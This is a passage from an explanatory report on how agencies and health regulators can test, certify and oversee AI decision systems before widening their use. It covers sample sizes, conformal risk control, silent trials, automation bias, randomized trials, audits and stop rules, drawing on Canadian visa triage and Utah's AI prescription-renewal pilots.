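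Savings often help justify adopting the system. Tao cites a page where a contractor credits modernization of the International Experience Canada program with saving the equivalent of 10 full-time employees. IRCC denies that its staffing cuts are linked to AI tools. Even so, an office that reassigns its staff will struggle to get them back at short notice.

If an AI takes the routine cases and people handle only the difficult ones, people's average time per case rises and their error rate probably does too. A manager who compares these figures with the AI's may conclude that the AI is better and give it more work, even though the people were handling harder cases.

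Staff can lose skill at both routine and hard cases. Experienced staff stop practicing routine decisions, and new staff never learn from them. An immigration officer who has assessed hundreds of ordinary visitors can more easily spot an odd application, but one who starts with the hardest files doesn't get the chance to learn what ordinary looks like. Blind checks like Canada's help preserve staff skill as well as measure the tool, provided the office doesn't leave them to a few specialists.

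The office can also lose its independent evidence. IRCC's original models were trained on applications from 2015 to 2017, before the tool existed, and the 2018 reviewers endorsed retraining every three months. If later training data includes the tool's own approvals, the next version can learn to repeat mistaken ones. The files that officers assess blind are the safest source of new examples for Tier 1, so cutting that sample would weaken both the check and the training data.

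### Which changes do the rules catch?

The EU's AI Act ties its requirements to a system's intended purpose, which is the use its provider specifies, including the context and conditions. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification." This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's main safety requirements or alters the system's assessed purpose. An organization that gives an ordinary system a new, high-risk purpose can take on its provider's legal duties.

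These rules would apply to the housing office if it gave the rent predictions a new, high-risk purpose. They are less suited to gradual changes. A lower threshold counts under the rules only if it goes beyond what the provider planned and affects compliance or purpose, and each small reduction may seem too minor to qualify. An office that reviews fewer decisions hasn't modified the system. It may be breaking the provider's instructions on human oversight, but somebody would have to notice the breach.

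Canada's directive is broader in that it requires a department to update its impact assessment when a system's functionality or scope changes. Adding every remaining country to the visitor visa tool changed its scope. The directive took effect in April 2020, and for older systems it served only as a guide to good practice, according to Nalbandian.

A duty to update an assessment doesn't require new evidence that the system works on the new cases. IRCC could publish a new questionnaire covering the whole world alongside a peer review that dates from the Chinese and Indian pilots. The duty also depends on the department noticing that the scope has changed, which would be easy when a country is added but much harder when officers have stopped questioning the tool.

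## How many correct decisions are enough to take the next step?

Utah initially required doctors to check renewals for 250 patients before Doctronic's AI could send prescriptions straight to pharmacies. That sample is large enough to expose a system that often makes mistakes, but far too small to rule out rare, serious ones or to show that the system is safe for each of the 192 drugs on its list.

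### What 250 clean cases rule out

Suppose each patient requests one renewal and the doctors find nothing wrong in any of the 250. This is kinder than the real results, since Doctronic's doctors questioned 9% of the renewals its AI recommended. Even so, a system that makes occasional mistakes could get through 250 cases by luck. If it errs with probability p in each case, the chance of no errors in n cases is

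(1 − p)^n.

An AI with an error rate of 1.2% has about a 5% chance of getting 250 cases in a row right. A higher error rate makes that even less likely, so after 250 cases without an error, statisticians conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is no more than 1.2%. A shortcut called the rule of three gives the same limit by dividing 3 by the number of cases. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who might think a procedure was safe because they had not yet had a disaster with it.

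| Cases without an error | Highest error rate still plausible | Chance that a one-in-500 error would have appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 1% |
| 250 (Utah's Phase One) | 1.2% | 39% |
| 1,250 (Phases One and Two) | 0.24% | 92% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 99.8% |

If the AI made a harmful error once in every 500 renewals, Phase One would probably end before anyone saw it.

There is much less evidence on each drug. Spread evenly over 192 drugs, 250 cases would be about 1.3 per drug. Even a drug with five cases and no errors could still have an error rate as high as 45%. To lower that upper limit to 0.1% for each drug, doctors would have to check 3,000 renewals per drug, or 576,000 in all.

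The rule of three also requires the cases to be independent and the chance of an error to be constant, according to the textbook *Statistics for Business*. Cases may not be independent when patients renew several drugs at once, because an AI that misses a patient's kidney disease may get all of that patient's renewals wrong. If 250 prescriptions came from 100 patients, they might count as only 100 independent cases, which would raise the limit to 3%. A software update halfway through could change the chance of an error.

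The reviewing doctors must also notice the AI's errors. The American College of Physicians told Utah's medical board that agreement between the AI and its reviewers does not by itself show that the tool is safe to work independently. If reviewers catch only half of the errors, 250 cases with no reported errors rule out only error rates above 2.4%.

The rule can be too pessimistic when people add up several limits. Suppose an identity check and a medical check each make no errors in 250 tests. Adding their 1.2% limits gives 2.4%, but the total would be that high only if both error rates were near their limits. If the checks fail independently, the correct limit for the whole process is still about 1.2%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes the rule for this compounding pessimism.

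### When the record contains errors

Most real records contain some errors, so a gate needs a pass mark. Utah set one for Legion Health, its second refill pilot. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with Legion's AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

Four disagreements in 250 would pass the first test, but the true disagreement rate could then be as high as 3.6%. Nine in 1,000 would pass the second, and the true rate could then be as high as 1.6%. An AI with a true rate of 3% would pass the first test about 13% of the time, while one with a true rate of 1% would fail it about 11% of the time. Reviewing more cases would make both errors less likely.

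The number of checked cases needed depends on how close the AI's true error rate is to the highest rate the institution will tolerate. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proves a minimum for situations where nothing distinguishes the cases the AI will get wrong from those it will get right. That minimum grows roughly with 1/d², where d is the gap between the two rates.

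Suppose the institution tolerates a 2% error rate, and accepts a 5% risk of approving a system at that limit and a 20% risk of holding back a better one. By the paper's formula, it needs a minimum of 610 checked cases if the better system's true error rate is 1%, and 2,730 if it is 1.5%. A system closer to the limit therefore takes much longer to approve, which may tempt its owner to ask for a looser limit.

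### Showing that the AI is no worse than staff

An institution may care more about whether the AI does as well as its staff than about a fixed error rate, but a small comparison can easily mislead. If the AI and the staff each make 12 errors in 250 cases, the AI's true error rate could still be almost four percentage points higher than the staff's.

A non-inferiority test deals with this by setting a margin in advance, the largest amount by which the AI may be worse. The AI passes only if the data rule out a bigger gap. When both sides have the same true error rate p, the number of cases needed on each side is about

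n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / m²,

where m is the margin. The 1.96 limits the chance of passing an AI that is worse by the full margin to 2.5%. The 0.842 gives an AI that is as good as the staff an 80% chance of passing.

If both sides err in 5% of cases and the margin is one percentage point, the test needs about 7,460 cases per side. Halving the margin quadruples the number to nearly 30,000.

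The comparison needs fewer cases if the AI and the staff decide the same ones, because only cases that one side gets right and the other gets wrong affect the result. If those make up 4% of the total, about 3,140 cases are enough. The institution still needs a reliable way to determine the right answers. If it treats the staff's decisions as correct, the AI can never score higher than they do.

Setting the margin means deciding how much harm to accept. In an office that makes 100,000 decisions a year, a margin of one percentage point could mean that 1,000 more people get wrong decisions. The office should explain what those people get in return, such as a much shorter wait, and it should set the margin before it sees the results.

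### Looking until the result is good

These calculations assume that the institution tests once, but a company that fails will want to try again. Suppose its system makes mistakes on 1.2% of cases, so it has a 5% chance of deciding 250 cases without a mistake. If the company may keep submitting new batches until one is free of mistakes, its chance of passing within ten attempts is 40% (1 − 0.95^10), even though the system never improves.

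One correction is to divide the permitted risk among the attempts. To keep the total risk at 5% over ten batches, each batch can have only a 0.5% chance of a false pass, which raises the requirement from 250 clean cases to about 440.

A sequential test allows the institution to look after every case. Suppose a state will reject any system that errs at least 2% of the time and hopes for one that errs 0.5% of the time. It can keep a running score:

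1. The score starts at 1.
2. After each correct decision, the state multiplies it by 1.0153 (0.995 / 0.98).
3. After each error, the state multiplies it by 0.25 (0.005 / 0.02).
4. The system passes if the score reaches 20.

For a system that errs 2% of the time, the average multiplier is exactly 1 (0.98 × 1.0153 + 0.02 × 0.25), so its score does not grow on average. The chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, no matter how often anyone checks it. A system that makes no errors reaches 20 and passes after 198 cases, and each error means it needs about 91 more correct decisions. A single test planned in advance would need about 150 cases without an error, so being able to check at any time requires about 50 more.

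The state must count every case from the start. If the company can restart the score whenever it announces a fix, it gets the same unlimited attempts as before. A major fix may justify a new test, but the state should then limit the number of tests or make each one stricter.

### Counting harm instead of errors

The error rate counts a needless refill of folic acid the same as a dangerous refill of apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots. Both drugs are on Doctronic's list. Suppose the state tolerates errors on 1% of folic acid renewals. If the average apixaban error does 20 times as much harm, keeping the expected harm per renewal the same means tolerating errors on only 0.05% of apixaban renewals. By the rule of three, that would take 300 renewals without an error for folic acid and 6,000 for apixaban. Utah's later rule of 250 prescriptions for each medication group would be nearly enough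 for folic acid but far too few for apixaban.

Harm can also help decide which actions need approval. *CASEL* (2026) tests a method that multiplies the estimated chance that an AI agent's action is wrong by the estimated consequences, then lets the agent carry out the lowest-scoring actions without approval. Averaged over levels of automation, this did half as much harm as ranking the actions by uncertainty alone. But in one experiment the method couldn't certify any harm limit below 0.014 on the paper's scale, although the actual harm at that setting was only 0.0035, because the small sample required a safety allowance of about 0.010. An institution may likewise need to check more cases before it can prove that a safe system meets a strict limit.

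By the same arithmetic, light sampling after launch, as in Phase Three of Doctronic's contract, can find few errors. If an error occurs once in 500 renewals, 10,000 renewals contain about 20 such errors, and doctors who review 5% of the renewals, the contract's minimum, would find one on average. There is a 37% chance that they would find none. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would have to review about 1,500 renewals. At a 5% sampling rate, the AI would by then have handled 30,000 renewals and made about 60 such errors.

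Doctors could use their time better by checking dangerous drugs more often. If requests are spread evenly over the list, the five clot-preventing drugs account for about 260 of every 10,000 renewals. Doctors could review all 260 and still have 240 of their 500 reviews left for the other drugs.

### Borrowing evidence from related cases

A drug manufacturer or an AI company could reasonably object that testing 3,000 cases for each of 192 drugs is unnecessary, because success with one blood pressure pill is some evidence about the next. A hierarchical model makes this idea precise by assuming that the error rates of related drugs vary around a common average. It estimates that average and how much the rates vary together, then uses both to improve the estimate for each drug.

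In a simple version, the group's record acts like extra cases for every member. Suppose error rates for other heart and blood pressure drugs cluster so tightly around 1% that membership in the group counts as 200 checked cases with two errors. A new drug with five clean cases then gets an estimated error rate of about 1% (2 / 205), and its highest plausible rate falls from 45% to 2.3%.

The calculation depends on the new drug resembling the others, which was doubtful for flecainide in Utah's group of heart and blood pressure drugs. If the AI wrongly renewed flecainide 10% of the time, it would still have a 59% chance of getting the first five cases right, and the model would then give the same reassuring 2.3%. Even after five errors in 50 cases, the estimate would be only 2.8% (7 / 250), because the other drugs' good record would outweigh them. A more flexible model could give less weight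 to the group when a drug looked unusual, but only after enough cases to show the difference.

Pooling makes most sense when the cases can go wrong for the same reasons. The list in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract includes benazepril, enalapril, lisinopril and ramipril, four closely related blood pressure drugs that call for much the same questions about kidneys and potassium. Good results with three of them are evidence about the fourth. Renewals and first prescriptions for acne have much less in common. An institution that has tried its AI on only one category has no data on how much error rates vary between categories, so the model's estimate for a second category would mostly reflect a guess.

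### Methods that come with a guarantee

Instead of approving or rejecting a whole system, an institution can use checked cases to decide how much to let it do alone. Conformal risk control does this with a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the AI works. *CRC-Router* (2026) applies it to medical AI, where the aim is to limit wrong accepts, meaning findings that the system both accepts without escalation and gets wrong. A simple version has three steps:

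1. Staff determine the right answers for n representative cases and record the AI's answers and confidence scores.
2. For each possible confidence threshold, they count the cases W that the AI would have decided alone and got wrong.
3. They choose the lowest threshold for which (W + 1) / (n + 1) is no higher than the permitted risk.

The added 1 allows for the next case going wrong. With 250 cases, the threshold can let through at most four wrong accepts if the limit is 2%, and at most one if it is 1%. If the limit is below about 0.4% (1 / 251), even 250 cases with no wrong accepts are not enough, and the AI would have to escalate everything.

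Under conformal risk control, four errors in 250 can meet a 2% limit, even though the same result left a true rate of 3.6% plausible in Legion's test. Conformal risk control keeps the average risk below the limit over many imagined repetitions of the whole procedure, so one unlucky set of checked cases can still produce a threshold that is too loose. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) raises this problem for a related method and aims instead to make each particular deployment likely to be safe, which is more useful for a state with one refill program.

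The guarantee can also seem stronger than it is if it limits errors as a share of all cases, including those the AI didn't decide alone. Suppose an office receives 1,000 claims, and its AI decides 100 of them alone and gets 15 wrong. The risk over all claims is 1.5%, which meets a 2% limit, but the error rate on the claims the AI decided is 15%. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) separates the two measures and gives ways to control either. Before human review is removed, the guarantee to ask for is usually one that limits the error rate on the cases the AI decides.

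*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) limits the second measure, the error rate among automatically approved entries, for software that extracts data from financial documents. It does this separately for each type of field and adjusts the calibration according to how closely a page's layout matches earlier ones. A benefits office could treat unfamiliar forms similarly.

### Why the guarantee lapses

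All these guarantees hold only if the checked cases represent the cases that come next. In the basic versions, the old and new cases must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistical properties. Expanding to a new category usually breaks this condition immediately.

Suppose Doctronic's AI wrongly accepts 0.5% of requests for blood pressure drugs and 8% of requests for clot-preventing drugs. If nine in ten requests are for blood pressure drugs, the overall risk is 1.25%, below a 2% limit. If requests are split evenly between the two, the risk rises to 4.25%. *CLEAR* (2025) warns that real data often violate exchangeability and that some conformal methods fail badly after even slight departures from it.

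If the state knows the new mix of cases, it can reweight the old ones to match. Each clot-preventing drug case would count five times, and each blood pressure case a little more than half. But the 25 clot-preventing cases among the original 250 would then carry half of the total weight, and the whole sample would be only about as informative as 90 equally weighted cases. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that large weights like these may call for a larger sample. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (Farinhas et al., 2024) weights past cases by their relevance to the new one, which can help when data drift gradually.

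Reweighting assumes that the error rate within each kind of case stays the same, which a change in the law could make false. It also needs old cases of every kind. If the sample contains no injections, reweighting the pill cases can't show how often the AI gets injections wrong. The guarantee in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) holds however often someone checks the results, but it still assumes that the correct weights are known when the mix of cases changes.

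*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies when an institution can promise both a maximum error rate and a minimum share of automated cases. The second promise matters because a system can meet almost any error limit by escalating nearly every case. The method estimates the error rate from old cases that have been checked and the share of automated cases from new ones that haven't. If it can't support both promises, the method doesn't certify the system.

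In 1,024 simulated settings, the method certified 583 when it was given the exact change in the case mix, and none of its guarantees failed. When it had to estimate the change, it certified only eight, again with no failed guarantees. A simpler method that treated its estimates as exact clearly failed in 662 settings. On a real change, from questions about encyclopedia articles to questions about news stories, the more careful method issued no certification.

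Liu and colleagues also proved that if an institution knows only a bound on how much the mix of cases can change, no procedure can reliably certify both promises, however many old cases it has. An agency about to open a new category is often in roughly that position. Checking more cases from the old category won't solve the problem, so the agency has to start checking cases from the new one.

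## Which tests can show that a harder category is safe to open?

An institution can start testing an AI on a new category before the AI decides any of those cases. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* proposes five stages, in order, for evaluating software that helps choose heart drugs: tests on data from past patients, silent tests on new patients, early use by clinicians, a randomized trial, and monitoring after release. Later stages generally give stronger evidence, but they cost more or expose more people to mistakes.

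### Replaying past cases

In a replay, the institution runs the AI on cases that staff have already decided. Replays are cheap and harm nobody, and they can include hundreds of hand-picked rare cases that might take years to arrive. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* replayed 493 hospital admissions and found that the model's antibiotic choices followed a set of prescribing standards more closely than the doctors' choices did. The researchers warn that this doesn't show the model's choices were safer or better for patients, because the study didn't measure patient outcomes.

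Old files can also make the task too easy, because they may contain a lab result or a letter that arrived after the decision. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that researchers usually test medical AI on selected, complete cases, whereas safe triage requires working from sparse histories and knowing what to ask next. A benefits agency should therefore give the AI only what was in the file on the day staff decided.

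### Outcomes that nobody recorded

A court can learn whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if a judge releases that defendant, as *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) explains. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can see. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Lakkaraju and colleagues formalized the problem for machine learning in 2017. The problem affects any replay that scores the AI against real outcomes.

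Suppose judges released 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 70 of them (10%) missed court. New software would release 800 of the same 1,000, including 150 whom the judges detained. The judges released the other 650, and 50 of those (7.7%) missed court. That lower rate doesn't show that the software would do better than the judges, because no one knows how many of the 150 would have missed court. If 40% of them had, the software's overall rate would be 13.8%. It could be anywhere from 6.3%, if none of them had, to 25%, if all of them had.

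Researchers might try to estimate the missing outcomes of detained defendants from released defendants with similar files, but judges may have seen something that the files don't record. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) tries to address this problem. There may also be no similar released defendants. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that people whom staff find very easy to refuse never appear among the known outcomes.

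Missing outcomes can greatly inflate a score. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's software on past mammograms from 115,973 British women. The software caught 91.3% of the cancers that screening had found at the time. When the researchers added cancers that appeared over the next 39 months, it caught 54.1%. The first human readers caught fewer by the same measure, 43.7%. Some of the later cancers may not have been visible on the original mammograms, so the lower figures may not reflect only mistakes.

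A benefits agency can often estimate how many qualified people it turned away by investigating a random sample of the claims it refused. Suppose it investigates 200 of 5,000 refusals and finds that 12 of the claimants qualified. That is 6% of the sample, which suggests about 300 people across all the refusals, though the true rate is probably between 3% and 10%. The sample has to include claims that looked hopeless and claims from people who never appealed.

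The agency should keep doing this after the AI takes over and also send staff a random sample of new claims to decide from scratch, because wrongful refusals may otherwise go undetected.

Courts can't release defendants at random to see what happens. But if they assign cases to judges at random, the more lenient judges will release some people whom stricter judges would have detained. Those people's records after release can partly show how similar defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved, though not how defendants whom every judge would detain would have.

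### Silent running

In silent running, the AI makes decisions about live cases but nobody acts on them, as in the silent trial of chest X-ray software. The institution can compare the AI's decisions with what staff decided and, later, with how the cases turned out. Silent running can also reveal technical problems that don't show up in a replay because the old data reached the AI in a different way.

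*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained to predict from ultrasound images which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. On past images, the model had a 90% chance of ranking a kidney that needed surgery above one that didn't. On live cases, this fell to 50%, no better than guessing, because the model flagged every kidney.

The new patients were younger, but adjusting for age barely helped. The main cause was a difference in file format between the old and new images. Once the team converted the new images, the score rose to about 85%. The team then retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on new patients, where it scored about 91%. The second trial mattered because the team had used the first to find and fix the problem.

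Kelly and colleagues ran Google's breast screening software silently at 12 London sites. The results, published in March 2026, cover 9,266 cases from late 2023 and early 2024. The researchers had chosen the software's threshold using older mammograms. After about two weeks, they found that the software would have recalled far more women for further tests than the first human readers did, so they changed the threshold.

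| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1: AI recalls | 11.3% | 6.7% |
| Service 1: first reader recalls | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| Service 2: AI recalls | 12.3% | 10.0% |
| Service 2: first reader recalls | 5.3% | 4.7% |

The AI's recall rate was meant to be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. The AI met this goal at service 1, but at service 2 its rate remained more than five points above the first reader's. In live use, the extra recalls would have given human arbitrators many more disagreements to settle. The researchers attribute the shift partly to newer X-ray machines and changes in how human readers worked.

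The silent run was a good test of recall rates but a poor test of missed cancers, because screening found only 73 cancers during the run and the researchers hadn't waited to see which cancers would appear later. They estimate that comparing the AI with human readers in one subgroup would take 150 to 200 cancers found by screening, or about 10,000 to 15,000 exams. An agency that wants to open a rare category may therefore have to run its system silently for years or pool its cases with other agencies.

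Silent running also can't show how people will react to the AI. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that silent running can't directly establish whether a tool reduces workload, because staff never use the tool's answers.

### What an agreement rate measures

Next, an institution can let the AI handle live cases while a person reviews every decision before it takes effect. Unlike silent running, this can show whether people understand the AI's letters and how long staff need to check its work. Institutions often summarize the results as an agreement rate, the share of cases where the reviewer and the AI reach the same decision.

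A system can reach a high agreement rate without any skill. If staff approve 95% of claims, a system that approves everything will agree with them 95% of the time, even though it approves every claim they would refuse. The agency should report agreement separately for claims that staff approve and claims that they refuse.

The AI and a reviewer can also agree because they make the same mistakes. Suppose each gets 90% of yes-or-no decisions right. If their errors are independent, they will agree 82% of the time and both be wrong in 1% of cases. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they will always agree and both be wrong in 10% of cases. Agreement is higher in the second case, but comparing their answers would miss ten times as many errors. Someone else should therefore check some of the cases on which they agree, ideally using information that neither the AI nor the reviewer had.

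The result also depends on the reviewer. *Man and machine* (2026) cites studies that found extreme differences among asylum and immigration judges even though cases were randomly assigned. If two people independently decide the same sample, the agency can compare the AI's disagreements with them to their disagreements with each other. It should also decide beforehand how to count cases on which the reviewers disagree, because that choice affected Utah's refill results.

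Sometimes the humans are wrong more often than the AI. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) gave GPT-5, a model from 2025, a legal problem that judges had faced in an earlier study. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, and the judges reached it 52% of the time. If GPT-5 had been scored on agreement with the judges, it would have seemed wrong about half the time. This shows why a test of agreement needs an independent reference standard, though one experiment with a clear legal answer doesn't show that GPT-5 is a better judge.

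Reviewers' satisfaction is even weaker evidence. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), five physicians rated answers to their own clinical questions. The physicians' satisfaction did not correlate with how accurate or relevant the cited literature was.

### Reviewers who see the answer first

Automation bias makes reviewers less likely to notice an AI's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested this in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

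Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Three of the six AI recommendations they received were sound, so the drop was probably larger where the advice was faulty. About 70% of the physicians consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it shows the harm from bad advice compared with good advice, but not whether AI made the physicians worse overall.

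AI can improve people's average accuracy while leading them into new mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered skin disease questions, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer only 65% of the time.

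The sources seemed to make a large difference. The physicians kept their correct answer in 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one source supported the AI's wrong answer, and in 23 of 25 when they thought none did. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the sources at random, so the questions with convincing sources may have been harder. Still, an agency shouldn't assume that citations will help its reviewers catch errors.

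This effect can make an AI look more accurate than it is. Suppose an AI errs in 10 of 100 cases and reviewers working alone would catch all 10 errors. If they keep to the right answer only 65% of the time after seeing the AI's wrong one, they will object to six or seven of the errors. The agency will then record an agreement rate of 93% or 94% instead of 90%.

When an AI is rarely wrong, reviewers who adopt its mistakes can do little harm overall. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists lost accuracy by adopting the AI's mistakes in 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2%). But the AI was wrong in only 120 observations, so pathologists were misled by about one in ten of its errors. If the AI makes more errors in a harder category, the total harm could be much greater even if reviewers are just as careful.

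In a blind review, the reviewer decides before seeing the AI's answer, as Canadian officers did for a sample of visitor visas. The agency has to record that first decision and use it to calculate agreement. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made their own estimates before seeing the AI's, then switched from a correct judgment to the AI's wrong one in about 7% of the 560 assessments with AI support. If the researchers had kept only the final answers, those cases would have counted as agreement with the AI.

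The AI, too, may need to answer without seeing the clinician's opinion. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) instructed a customized version of GPT-4 to analyze each case before considering the clinician's opinion. When clinicians entered their opinions along with the case, the AI's answer still contained all three of their diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen any opinion.

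Blind review takes more work and may not produce the best final decisions. In Everett and colleagues' randomized trial with 70 clinicians, those who saw the AI's answer first scored 85% and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who saw it first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. An agency could therefore use blind review to measure a new system, then show reviewers the AI's answer in ordinary work once the agency knows the answers are good.

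Measures short of full blinding can also help reviewers. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that showing people the evidence an AI had gathered, but not its verdict, raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and did not reduce it when the AI was wrong. Reviewers also need to hear how earlier cases turned out. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found in an experiment that psychology students who got no feedback did not adjust how much they relied on an assistant.

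### Randomized comparisons

The best way to learn whether AI changes people's outcomes is to choose at random which cases are handled with it or which staff use it. Any unrecorded differences between the two groups are then due to chance. Sweden's MASAI trial did this for breast screening, but such trials are rare. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* could link only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices cleared in the United States to registered prospective trials.

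*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial at 16 Kenyan clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients but aren't physicians, to work with or without an AI that commented on their notes. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients, and reviewers who didn't know which officers had used the AI judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days.

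Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but that result was compatible with no effect or a slight increase. Officers with AI wrote better notes and treatment plans. A test that measured only the notes would have suggested a clearer benefit to patients than the trial found.

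The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, but not to measure rare harms. Detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients, according to calculations the researchers cite. The trial tested AI as an adviser, so its results can't support letting AI treat patients alone.

A trial can also underestimate how much people will rely on the AI later. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges who follow an algorithm more readily when it advises them on a larger share of their cases. If real judges behave this way, a trial that gives them advice on half of their cases won't show how they will act when they get it on every case.

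### Audits after release

After release, auditors can examine far more cases than a trial could include, so they are more likely to find rare errors. They can also notice when performance declines. But they find mistakes only after those mistakes have reached people, and without a comparison group they can't tell how many would have happened without the AI.

An audit's result depends heavily on what the auditors ask. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a review of 1,469 records from Kenyan clinics. The AI's guidance followed local guidelines in 99% of them, but physicians found harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes. The AI also helped clinicians remove a risk from their own notes in 118 cases. An audit that checked only whether the guidance followed the guidelines would have missed both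 the harmful recommendations and the removed risks, much as the veterans' agency's checklist missed the legal defects in its letters.

### Who should do the testing?

Developers do much of the testing themselves. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found 131 studies of 36 AI products that analyze eye images. Only 38% of the studies were independent of the manufacturer, and seven of the products had no published peer-reviewed evidence.

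A result can be right even when the developer was involved. Kelly and colleagues, who included Google staff, reported that Google's software recalled too many women. Developers also know the system best and can often fix the problems a test reveals. But they have a reason to choose favorable cases or stop testing when the results look good.

An agency knows its files and the law better than outsiders do, but it may have promised savings or announced a launch date. Outsiders have less at stake, though they need access to the case files and help understanding them.

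The developer can still do some of the work if it never sees the test cases. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the developer used 10,000 cases from each screening center to set its threshold, and the researchers left those women out of the test. An agency could have outsiders draw the test sample, keep it from the developer and publish the results, good or bad. The outsiders' pay and future contracts shouldn't depend on whether the system passes.

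### The cost of waiting

More testing also delays any good the AI could do, and the service it would replace may be slow and inaccurate. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Ho, 2026) reports that in 2017 injured veterans waited an average of five to seven years for a decision on their appeals, and an estimated 7% died waiting. It also cites a finding that 44% of food stamp denials are incorrect. As with triage, a fair test compares the AI with the service people actually get, including its delays.

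AI may also help staff most on the cases they find hardest. According to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, a chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles improved their accuracy by 40% on average, and most in the most difficult scenarios. This result is a good reason to let staff use AI on hard cases early, but it is not evidence that the AI could decide those cases alone.

Opening a harder category too early is dangerous because software repeats its errors in every similar case. A caseworker who misunderstands a rule affects only their own claimants, and a colleague may notice the mistake.

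How long a fault lasts can decide whether an early start is worthwhile. Suppose staff wrongly decide 8% of 2,000 claims a month, and tests suggest that the AI would get 5% wrong. Starting six months earlier would prevent 360 wrong decisions. But suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a hidden fault makes the AI get 30% wrong.

If the agency notices the fault after a month and gives the claims back to staff, the fault causes 440 extra wrong decisions. On average, starting early still prevents 200 wrong decisions (0.8 × 360 − 0.2 × 440). If the fault lasts all six months, it causes 2,640 extra wrong decisions, and starting early adds 240 on average.

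### Stop rules and the return to staff

A stop rule states in advance which results will make the institution pause the AI. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends such rules for limited rollouts. Without one, managers who have already announced a launch will have to decide under pressure whether a bad result justifies a pause.

Suppose an agency tolerates a 2% error rate. Each month, reviewers blindly check 100 random decisions, and the agency stops the AI if they find six or more errors. If the true rate rises to 10%, each monthly check has about a 94% chance of stopping the AI. If it rises to 5%, the chance is only 38%, so the fault could last several months. A larger sample would catch it sooner. An AI that stays at 2% has about a 17% chance of an unnecessary stop over a year, which is tolerable if staff can take over easily.

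Some events should stop the AI after a single case, as a critical failure does in Utah's acne pilot. It also helps if someone outside the project can call for a stop. In the Kenyan trial, an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend that the researchers change, suspend or end the trial. The researchers had to report serious events to the board within 48 hours.

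A stop rule is useful only if people can take the cases back. An agency can test this by having staff handle the new category without the AI for one day every few months, timing the work and noting what goes wrong. They may discover that nobody still has access to the old software, or that a form now collects answers only the AI uses. Staff should also practice finding everyone a fault might have affected, because stopping the AI doesn't correct the decisions it has already made. If staff don't see the AI's answers that day, their decisions can serve as a blind check on the AI.
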